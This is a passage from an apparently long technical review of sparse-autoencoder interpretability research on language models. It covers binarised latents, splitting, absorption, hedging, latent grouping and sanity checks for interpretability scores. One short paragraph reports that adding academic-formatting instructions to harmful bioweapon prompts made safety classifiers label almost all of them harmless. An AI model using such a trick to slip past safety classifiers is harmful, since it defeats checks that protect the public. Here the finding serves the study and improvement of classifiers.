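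Quirke and colleagues also tested whether more interpretable latents matter more to the model. They sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by interpretability score, divided them into bins with about the same total number of activations, and zero-ablated one bin at a time. All the bins had the same effect on prediction error except two with very high scores, which had a larger effect. Over most of the range, a latent's score therefore did not predict its importance. The experiment covered one layer of the smaller model and did not include a continuous transcoder, so it can't show whether binarising caused this pattern.

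The report's text and its own table disagree about another test, sparse probing, in which classifiers must detect concepts from a small number of latents. According to the text, the binary transcoders did worse than the continuous ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards. (Fine-tuning here means further training to make the language model's predictions with the transcoder match its original ones.) The scores for SmolLM2-135M are:

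| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The binary transcoders were behind on sparse probing only in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. Unless the table contains an error, they were better in most layers even before fine-tuning, although they reconstructed less well. Quirke and colleagues still don't recommend binary models for most purposes, but suggest that future dictionaries could mix binary and continuous latents.

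### Using several bits for one magnitude

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on/off latents in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They penalised the entropy of each latent's activity over a batch of tokens, which favours latents that rarely change, rather than limiting how many latents are on for each token. They also penalised correlations between latents. Their main experiments used the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

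Cho and colleagues report no dense latents, which seems to contradict the results of Quirke and colleagues. The two studies use different penalties, but they also measure activity differently. Cho and colleagues needed magnitudes to select examples for interpreting the latents, so they calculated them from the distance between each bit and its average value. On this measure, a bit that is usually 1 is most active when it switches to 0, so a bit with a low rate of activity can still be 1 most of the time.

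Cho and colleagues also conclude that binarising loses no more information than the alternatives they tested, but their figures support this for only some of them. The binary autoencoder's reconstruction loss was roughly 25% to 100% higher than a TopK SAE's in all five layers they tested. In one layer its loss was 0.04, compared with 0.00003 for a ReLU SAE. A fair comparison would match the number of active latents, since a ReLU SAE can reconstruct almost perfectly if enough of them are on. The binary autoencoder had more interpretable latents than the TopK SAE in four of the five layers, but its average interpretability score was lower in all five.

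Their most useful experiment for measuring the cost of a single bit gave each direction several bits. Two bits, read as a binary number and rescaled, allow the magnitudes 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Four bits allow 16 levels. Cho and colleagues kept the number of directions fixed and obtained these results for one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Bits per direction | Reconstruction loss | Active units | Average interpretability score |
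|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

The second bit gave three quarters of the total improvement, so a coarse measure of magnitude recovers much of what a single bit loses. The number of active units fell by almost half. Cho and colleagues suggest this happened because a model restricted to single bits splits a continuous property, such as colour, into several units, which the extra bits merge again. If so, the number of units in a binary dictionary partly reflects the rule that a unit can't vary in strength.

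Individual bits can also lose their meaning. With two bits, the bit worth 1/3 is on at magnitudes 1/3 and 1 but off at 2/3, so "on" no longer means that more of the property is present. Cho and colleagues interpreted the combined value rather than the separate bits.

### On/off latents as inputs to classifiers

Binarising looks better when the goal is to classify whole texts. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They summed each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text, then replaced the total with 1 if it was above 1 and 0 otherwise. A simple classifier then learned a weight for each bit.

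The classifiers using bits did better on average than probes on the model's original activations and than a method based on word counts. But the probes used only the last token, while the bits summarised the whole text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binarising. The advantage was also small in the separate results Gallifant and colleagues list for toxicity detection in several languages. In 12 comparisons, SAE latents did better than the original activations in seven, worse in four and the same in one, and no difference exceeded 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

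Comparing the same latents with and without binarising shows its effect more clearly. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token and then binarising the totals could make the classifier worse. With all the latents, the binarised totals did about as well as the best version that kept magnitudes, which was sometimes slightly ahead, so Gallifant and colleagues prefer the binarised totals partly for their simplicity and efficiency.

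When the threshold applies to a latent's total activation across tokens, the resulting bit retains some information about magnitude. A latent with an activation of 0.6 on only one token gets a 0, but a latent with that activation on two tokens has a total of 1.2 and gets a 1.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared latents with original activations for detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and kept its magnitude. On artificially generated prompts, these classifiers matched or slightly beat those using the original activations. On prompts written by people, using only the last token worked better than taking the highest activation across the prompt.

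The latents helped explain the classifiers' mistakes. One latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting counted strongly as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers using latents and those using the original activations both labelled almost all of them harmless. The unwanted correlation was in the training data, but the latents made it easier to find.

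The same researchers also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes/no questions. Each question compares one latent's activation with a threshold that training can place anywhere. In the tree they present, all the thresholds were close to 0, so it made little use of magnitudes and in effect tested whether each latent was active at all. The trees did worse than the classifiers that used a weighted sum of all the latents. This gap doesn't show how much binarising hurts performance, because a small tree also uses far fewer latents.

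Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, has a different reason for discarding magnitudes. He argues that they are not yet well understood or easy to interpret. His method helps economists find differences between groups of texts, such as the survey answers of people who did and did not receive some information. It counts an SAE latent as present in a text if the latent is on for any token, then tests whether each latent is present more often in one group. A difference in the share of texts containing a concept is easier to explain than a difference of 0.7 in average activation. Carlson still finds magnitudes useful for selecting the examples from which a language model writes a description.

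However, the bit in this method depends on text length. A latent that is on for 0.1% of tokens, independently for each token, appears in 18% of 200-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. If one group writes longer answers, many concepts can appear more common in that group even when their rate per token is the same. A latent that is on for 10% of tokens appears in nearly every text, so its bit can't distinguish between groups.

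### Why bits classify better than they reconstruct

A classifier can combine many bits that carry evidence about the same property. Suppose each unit's activation is the sum of a shared property and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A researcher can estimate the property by averaging either the units' activations or the bits produced by splitting each unit's activations at their median.

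| Number of units | R² with magnitudes | R² with bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 10 | 91% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

Reducing a single unit's activation to on or off loses more than a third of the information its magnitude gives about a property. With 100 units, the loss is about 5%. Noise makes the units switch on at different values of the property, so the share of units that are on approximates the property's strength.

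Reconstruction does not benefit from this averaging. If two latents have directions at right angles, an error in one magnitude can't cancel an error in the other. Binarising 100 independent latents with c = 1 in an otherwise perfect dictionary therefore loses about half of the variance, the same fraction as binarising one. The results of Quirke and colleagues fit this difference, since the same binary transcoders reconstructed worse but did better at sparse probing in most layers.

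The effect of binarising also depends on whether the dictionary was trained with binary activations. A dictionary trained this way can learn a suitable length for each direction and use additional latents to represent different strengths. An ordinary SAE binarised after training lacks these adjustments. The latent for Python documentation would still be on in unrelated text, and its weak activations would count as much as its strong ones.

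A claim that binarising improves a result needs a comparison of on/off values with magnitudes from the same latents, with tokens combined in the same way. It also needs enough data, because binarising can increase the measured correlation by chance, especially in small samples. In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.3, a median split did so in 24% of samples of 50 observations, but in only 4% of samples of 300.

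Researchers can estimate how much variance each latent will lose before binarising, because c requires only the mean and standard deviation of the latent's nonzero activations. A latent with c near 0.25 loses little, while one with c near 1 loses about half its variance. In the second case, part of the latent's apparent importance may shift to any other latent that tends to be on when the first is strong.

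## Grouping activations into units: splitting, merging and absorption

Two latents that tend to be on together may be separate units or two pieces of one. Researchers face the same choice when they group neurons, latents, inputs or the examples that activate one neuron, and each way of grouping starts from an assumption about what belongs together. An SAE also groups activations during training, and its width and sparsity penalty affect whether it splits one property across several latents or merges several properties into one latent.

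### Grouping inputs

The oldest approach groups inputs that have similar activations. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then clustered its activations. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate ones, although nobody had given the network these categories.

In k-means clustering, a common method today, the researcher chooses a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm searches for the K centres that minimise the total squared distance from each activation vector to its nearest centre. In the layer with red and blue eggs and cubes, the four types of object sit at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). With K = 2, a split by colour and a split by shape have the same error, so the algorithm may return either. Doubling the colour neuron's activations would make it return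 colour. With K = 4 it returns the four objects. No K gives colour and shape as two separate units, because each image belongs to exactly one cluster. K-means therefore takes as given the number of groups, the scale of the activations and the rule that groups don't overlap.

### Separating the meanings of one neuron

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clusters only the examples that strongly activate one neuron, so that each cluster should show one of the neuron's meanings. Foote represents each example by the list of products of the neuron's inputs and weights, and compares these lists by cosine similarity.

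Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 0) and receives the inputs (3, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5). The weighted sum is 3 for both. The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.74 because they share the third number, which has a weight of zero. Multiplying each input by the weights, element by element, gives (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). These are at right angles, so the method assigns the two inputs to different meanings.

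Foote applied this to GPT-2 small, collecting for each neuron up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. One neuron had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. In another, examples of the main meaning outnumbered those of a second meaning by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a researcher who read 20 random examples would miss the second meaning about two-thirds of the time.

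The number of meanings found depends on the method's settings. Clusters merge if their distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is below 0.5, meaning the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. The 75% cut-off removes any meaning that appears only at weaker activations, and La Rosa and colleagues found many such meanings in image classifiers.

The method's results also depend on which axes are used to describe the neuron's input. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees turns the weights in the example into (1.41, 0, 0) and the inputs into (2.12, −2.12, 5) and (2.12, 2.12, 5). The neuron's sum is still 3 for both inputs, but the products are now (3, 0, 0) for both, so the method no longer separates the two meanings. This weakness matters in practice because neurons in a language model read from the residual stream, whose axes are no more special than other directions.

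### Combining neurons into a probe

A property may also be spread over several neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for such groups with *k-sparse probes*, linear classifiers that may use at most k neurons. They probed for over 100 properties in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Finding the best group is hard because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains 1.4 billion groups of three. Researchers usually take a shortcut, such as training a probe on all the neurons and keeping the neurons with the largest weights. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that provably finds the best group.

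Sparse probing takes the property as given, and which neurons it finds depends on the negative examples. For example, a researcher might want the neurons for "is a politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish politician neurons from neurons for politics in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, it can't distinguish politician neurons from neurons for people, because few random tokens are people's names.

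Gurnee and colleagues use a probe's precision and recall to check whether the chosen neurons represent something narrower or broader than the property being tested. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with the property that the probe finds. High precision with low recall may mean that the neurons represent something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall suggests that they represent a broader property or are polysemantic.

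In early layers, they found small groups of polysemantic neurons that jointly marked compounds such as "social security". In middle layers, single neurons seemed to mark contexts such as Python code, though they caution that their methods can't establish that a neuron has only one meaning. Some properties that had one neuron in a smaller model had several more specific neurons in a larger model, so splitting is not unique to SAEs.

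### Why dictionaries split

Splitting in SAEs usually means that one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give a harmless example from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. One dictionary had a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They train probes on k latents and then on k + 1, and count a split if the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. This test requires deciding beforehand that "starts with L" is one property.

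*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how growing dictionaries often add latents that are only more selective versions of existing ones. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can split one of the network's features in this way and still score well on common evaluations.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov et al., 2024) gives an example of a split into less natural pieces. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with the name mentioned only once. One relevant property is whether that name came first or second. This property has two values, but SAEs trained on one attention head's activations split it over ten or more latents. Each latent was on for a small set of sentences with no clear common meaning, and the sets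 hardly overlapped. SAEs trained with other random seeds or other data found latents that were more similar than expected by chance, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the split.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 100 dimensions. Each data point is one of two centres, μ or −μ, chosen with equal probability, plus independent normal noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Both centres are at distance 2 from the origin. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. SAEs trained with only two latents found this solution for some values of the sparsity penalty λ.

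Makelov and colleagues compared the best version of this two-latent dictionary with a dictionary of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the data distribution. The random dictionary, for which they tuned only the scale of the encoder weights, had a lower total loss at every λ they tested, up to the point where the two-latent dictionary was off for almost all inputs. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so more data wouldn't reverse the result. When they trained SAEs with many latents, many of the latents also stayed active.

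This happens because the cluster accounts for little of the variation. The average squared length of an activation is 100 from the noise plus 4 from the centre. Two latents that point along μ and −μ can reconstruct only what lies on the line between the centres, which is 5 of the 104 units, or about 5%. With 1,000 random directions, some point roughly towards any given activation, and their sum recovers part of the noise. This lowers the loss, which has no term for the number of clusters. Dictionaries should split in this way wherever differences within a group are much larger than differences between groups.

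Makelov and colleagues argue that, despite their own example, splitting need not be a failure, because a property with two values may not belong to the best sparse description of a network's states. They designed the variation within clusters in their artificial data to be noise, but in a language model such variation may be information that later layers use.

They also describe groupings that look wrong but still work. In one, all names are arranged in a circle and each pair of neighbours has one latent. Every name then belongs to two pairs, and the sum of two latents identifies it. No latent stands for a single name, so a search for a "Mary" latent would fail, but a researcher could still change Mary to John by swapping a few latents. Their SAEs resembled this arrangement more than any other they considered, with latents for small overlapping sets of names. An arrangement with one latent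 for every full combination of names and order would be worse, because changing one name would require replacing the whole description.

### Which properties get the latents

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so splitting one property among several can leave fewer for others. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), treats this as an allocation problem. If feature *i* is on with probability pᵢ and leaves an error Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents, the best dictionary minimises Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ) for a fixed total number of latents. This formula assumes that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves one feature.

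Minimising the loss can mean dividing one common feature among more latents while rare features get none. If a feature lies on a circle of radius 1, with latents spaced evenly around it and only the nearest one on, the average squared error is 0.050 with 8 latents and 0.013 with 16. If the feature is on for 10% of tokens, the 8 extra latents lower the average error over all tokens by 0.0037. Those 8 latents could instead represent 8 rare features of strength 1 that the dictionary has missed, but that would lower the error more only if each rare feature is on for more than about 1 token in 2,200.

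The length of a feature's vector, as well as how often the feature occurs, can affect whether an SAE learns a latent for it. In the sentences about Mary and John, SAEs often found a latent for each of the 216 possible recipients, but never for more than 22 of the repeated names, although the names in both roles had about the same effect on the model's output. The recipients' vectors were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of these vectors from the activations, SAEs found more latents for the repeated names.

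### Absorption

In ordinary splitting, the pieces together cover the original property and each is easy to recognise. In absorption, more specific latents take over some of a general latent's cases, leaving it with unexpected gaps. Chanin and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty favours absorption whenever one feature is on only if another is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can take over that case from a latent for "starts with S".

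Let **f**₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and **f**₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is **f**₁ + **f**₂ for the word "short", **f**₁ for other words that start with S, and 0 for all other words. The natural dictionary has one latent for each direction. For any number δ between 0 and 1, we can change this dictionary by subtracting δ**f**₂ from the encoder weights of latent 1 and adding δ**f**₁ to the decoder direction of latent 2.

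| Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f**₁ | 1 | 0 | **f**₁ |
| **f**₁ + **f**₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)**f**₁ + (**f**₂ + δ**f**₁) = **f**₁ + **f**₂ |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. On tokens with both features, the magnitudes sum to 2 − δ instead of 2, so the average penalty falls by λδ times the probability that both features are on. The loss is lowest at δ = 1, where latent 1 is off for "short".

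The penalty in this proof depends only on magnitudes. The loss that Templeton and colleagues used also multiplies each magnitude by the length of the latent's direction, and for latent 2 that length grows to √(1 + δ²). At δ = 1, absorption therefore reduces the loss on each token with both features by 0.59 instead of 1, which is still a reduction.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training small SAEs on artificial data. The SAE recovered independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only with another. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent could stay on as a weak correction. On tokens with both features, the latent's activation was 0.22 when the general feature had strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9 and 0 at strength 0.75. Whether a partly absorbed latent counts as on can therefore depend on small differences in the feature's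 strength.

In Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to mark words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was off for "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was on. This latent's cosine similarity with the probe was only about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

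To test whether this contribution mattered, they gave the model prompts that asked for a word's first letter and measured the correct letter's score minus the average score of the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent changed this measure far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared, so the model's answer depended on the part of the latent that carried "starts with S".

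Chanin and colleagues also estimated how common absorption is. For each letter, they found the main latent, or several if the property had split, and collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all these latents were off. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one latent's ablation effect exceeded every other latent's by at least 1.0 and that latent had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. It rose with the SAE's width and sparsity, and absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

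The absorption rate probably misses many cases. It excludes tokens where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't cover layers after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to a later token, so ablation at the original token has little effect.

Some counted cases may be doubtful, however. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and 0.025 is low: in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, more than a tenth of random directions would exceed it. The ablation requirement is stricter, but ablation removes the latent's whole contribution. The rate does not include the check that made the "short" case convincing, which was to remove the probe's direction as well. First letters are unusually well defined, so the rates may not carry over to properties with vaguer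 boundaries.

### Hedging

An SAE with too few latents has the opposite problem and mixes correlated features into one latent, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features at right angles, where the second was on in 20% of the cases where the first was on and never otherwise. The latent's direction combined the two, with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

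The earlier formula for a TopK SAE with *k* = 1, tan 2φ = 2*r*, predicts this result. Tokens with both features are *r* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times as common as tokens with the first alone, so the latent lies 13 degrees from the first feature and the ratio of the two components is 0.24. The cause is again the reconstruction error, because a slightly wrong direction for the first feature adds less error than ignoring the second. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves the corresponding result for an L0 that is too low.

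When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the SAE's constant vector included part of the second feature. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for features that were positively correlated and could also occur separately.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
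| Condition | One feature is on only if another is | Any correlation between features |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |
| Visible in | Encoder and decoder, differently | Encoder and decoder, alike |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should move along the new latents' directions. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages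 use mainly for such links.

The network itself may have merged the features, as Elhage and colleagues saw happen to correlated features in their toy networks. A dictionary with one direction for them would then be right. The artificial data can't settle the question, because Chanin and colleagues put the two features at right angles themselves. In the "rel" case, the activations evidently vary in at least two directions, since the new latent could not otherwise have separated the two properties. This is some evidence against merging, but the experiment doesn't show whether later layers use the difference.

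Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so changing the width can't solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs try to avoid absorption by requiring the first latents in the list to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a longer list, and so on. If a general latent failed to fire where it should, the shorter lists would reconstruct the activation less well. But each short list is in effect a narrow SAE, so hedging gets worse. Chanin and colleagues gave the shorter lists less weight in the loss, so that the two errors partly cancelled. This improved scores on several evaluations of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but they showed that one weight for each list can't always balance the two errors for every feature.

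A wide dictionary can also merge properties. In the layer with eggs and cubes, the sparsity penalty favoured features for whole objects over separate features for colours and shapes.

### Grouping latents into families

If a dictionary has split a property, researchers can try to reassemble it by grouping latents. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues explain why this can fail in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026).

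They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved feature. In *capture*, a small fixed set of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and their magnitudes give the position on it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. *Dilution* is a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant latents overlap. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, they saw shattering, then capture, then dilution as they increased the number of active latents.

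Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs and selected the latents that best reconstructed each curve. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. On the curve for calendar years, some latents were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. No one latent would suggest that the years form a single curve.

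Comparing the directions of latents is a poor way to find such groups. Suppose a dictionary captures a circle with four latents that point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The cosine similarity between any two is 0 or −1, so a search for similar directions would not group them. But on most of the circle two neighbouring latents are active at once, so a search for latents that activate together could link all four.

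Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which latents are on together. Simple counts can mislead, because latents that are on for most tokens coincide with everything, and two concepts may occur together in text without forming one feature. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It assigns each latent a state sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent is on and −1 if it is off, and gives a pattern of states the probability

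p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents *i* and *j* depend on each other when the states of all other latents are fixed. It is positive if the two tend to be on together and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on.

Suppose a latent for recipes is on for half of all tokens. Latents for flour and ovens are each on for 40% of the recipe tokens and 10% of the others, and within each group they are independent. Both are on for 8.5% of all tokens, more than the 6.25% expected by chance. Their coupling in the Ising model is still 0, because their couplings to the recipe latent explain the excess.

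Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on latents for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and the conditional probability that one latent is on when another is gave the clearest groups. Cosine similarity and the correlation between magnitudes failed to recover the groups. Correlation can miss a strong one-sided link. For example, if latent A is on for 0.1% of tokens and latent B for 5%, including every token where A is on, the correlation between their on/off states is only 0.14. The test was small, with three latents per concept that the researchers had chosen using labels.

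Bhalla and colleagues also ran the Ising method without labels on one SAE. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one that seemed to track measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still describe such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

Fitting the model to on/off states adds assumptions. A latent counts as on at any activation above 0, so weak activations caused by interference count as much as strong ones. Discarding magnitudes can also create couplings. Suppose the recipe latent is now on for every token, strongly for half of them and weakly for the rest, while the latents for flour and ovens behave as before. The recipe latent's state no longer varies, so it can't account for the other two coinciding, and the model gives them a direct coupling of 0.15 instead of 0.

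Detecting negative couplings takes a lot of data. Two unrelated latents that are each on for 0.01% of tokens would coincide about 0.1 times in a sample of ten million. Finding no coincidences in that sample would not show whether they avoid each other, and an expected count of three would take around 300 million tokens. The switching rule can also produce negative couplings, because in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs one latent can switch on only if another stays off. The SAE in the search without labels was a BatchTopK model, so part of any avoidance between its latents may come from the switching rule rather than from a shared feature.

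## Whether a readable description shows that a unit is real

Researchers usually introduce a new unit with a description, such as "is on for Arabic script", and evidence that the description fits. Many then argue that the unit belongs to the network and is not a product of the method or text used to find it. They reason that people or language models can describe when the unit is on, which would not happen by chance if the unit were unrelated to the network's own features.

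The second premise concerns how often arbitrary units get a readable description. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a unit is equally likely to be genuine or arbitrary, and that 90% of genuine units are readable. If 10% of arbitrary units are readable too, a readable description raises the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of a genuine unit. If 80% of arbitrary units are readable, the odds rise only to 9 to 8. The argument therefore requires measuring how often arbitrary units are readable.

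### One coordinate with three descriptions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through BERT, a language model from Google, and recorded one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from the last layer. For a given coordinate of this vector, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection.

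Coordinate 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection. The sentences from the website Quora that activated it most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. In those from novels, a character took an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four collections.

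They also showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets were chosen. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on a coordinate, some contained those furthest along a random direction, and some contained random sentences.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
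| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns were much more common in the top sentences than in random sentences, and people tend to have this comparison in mind when they say that a pattern can't be chance. But random directions were as readable as coordinates, so finding a pattern was no reason to think that a direction was special. The samples were too small to rule out a true difference between the two of about 20 percentage points either way.

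Random directions are readable because BERT places similar sentences close together. If a collection has eight topics that form tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle, the ten sentences furthest along any given direction will usually come from one cluster. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest cluster differs from one collection to the next. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, with the most generous reporting 1.6 per direction and the strictest 0.56.

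Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In a single collection, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of coordinate-word pairs, and they found one for 23% to 30%. The trend held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce in all four at once. They recommend testing every description on several datasets.

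The result does not show that all neurons are as arbitrary as random directions. The BERT coordinates are axes of a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons, and Network Dissection, using the same kind of control, found neurons more interpretable than random directions.

### Descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

Automated interpretability scores are stricter than reading ten examples, because the description has to predict activity on new text. But they can be high even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the method to transformers with random weights, and the scores did not distinguish them from trained ones. A random transformer's activations still depend on its input, so a latent can track a word or a kind of text. A readable latent may therefore reflect patterns in the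 text more than what the network has learned.

The same control works well where researchers know what a trained network should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a study of transformers trained on chess transcripts. These transformers need to track the board to predict legal moves. The study measured how well single latents classified properties of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48, and SAEs trained on a random transformer scored 0.11. When the researchers used the latents to rebuild the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

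Even there, one high score was misleading. Latents from the first layer rebuilt the board with a score of 0.52, although probes found little information about the board in that layer. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, whose positions anyone can guess without following the game.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. If a score reflects learned features, an SAE that can't fully learn them should do much worse. They built three baselines:

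- In the *frozen decoder*, every latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder weights and thresholds are trained as usual.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs excite each latent stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

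They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Besides explained variance and automated interpretability, they used sparse probing with one or five latents and an editing test. The editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces latent values at "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". The model's output should then put Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

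The best baseline on each test came close to the fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures come from different baselines, however, as the results for a BatchTopK SAE at one layer of Gemma show:

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
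| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At the other two layers, editing scores were close to 0.5 for both trained SAEs and baselines. An edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5, because it fails to make the intended change but preserves everything else, so the scores at those layers provide little evidence about whether training matters.

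Still, the small gaps in interpretability and single-latent probing are surprising given how much of the SAE was random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

### What the baselines still learn

The interpretability result is less surprising for the two baselines that restrict the decoder. A description covers when a latent is on, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is trained freely in both baselines.

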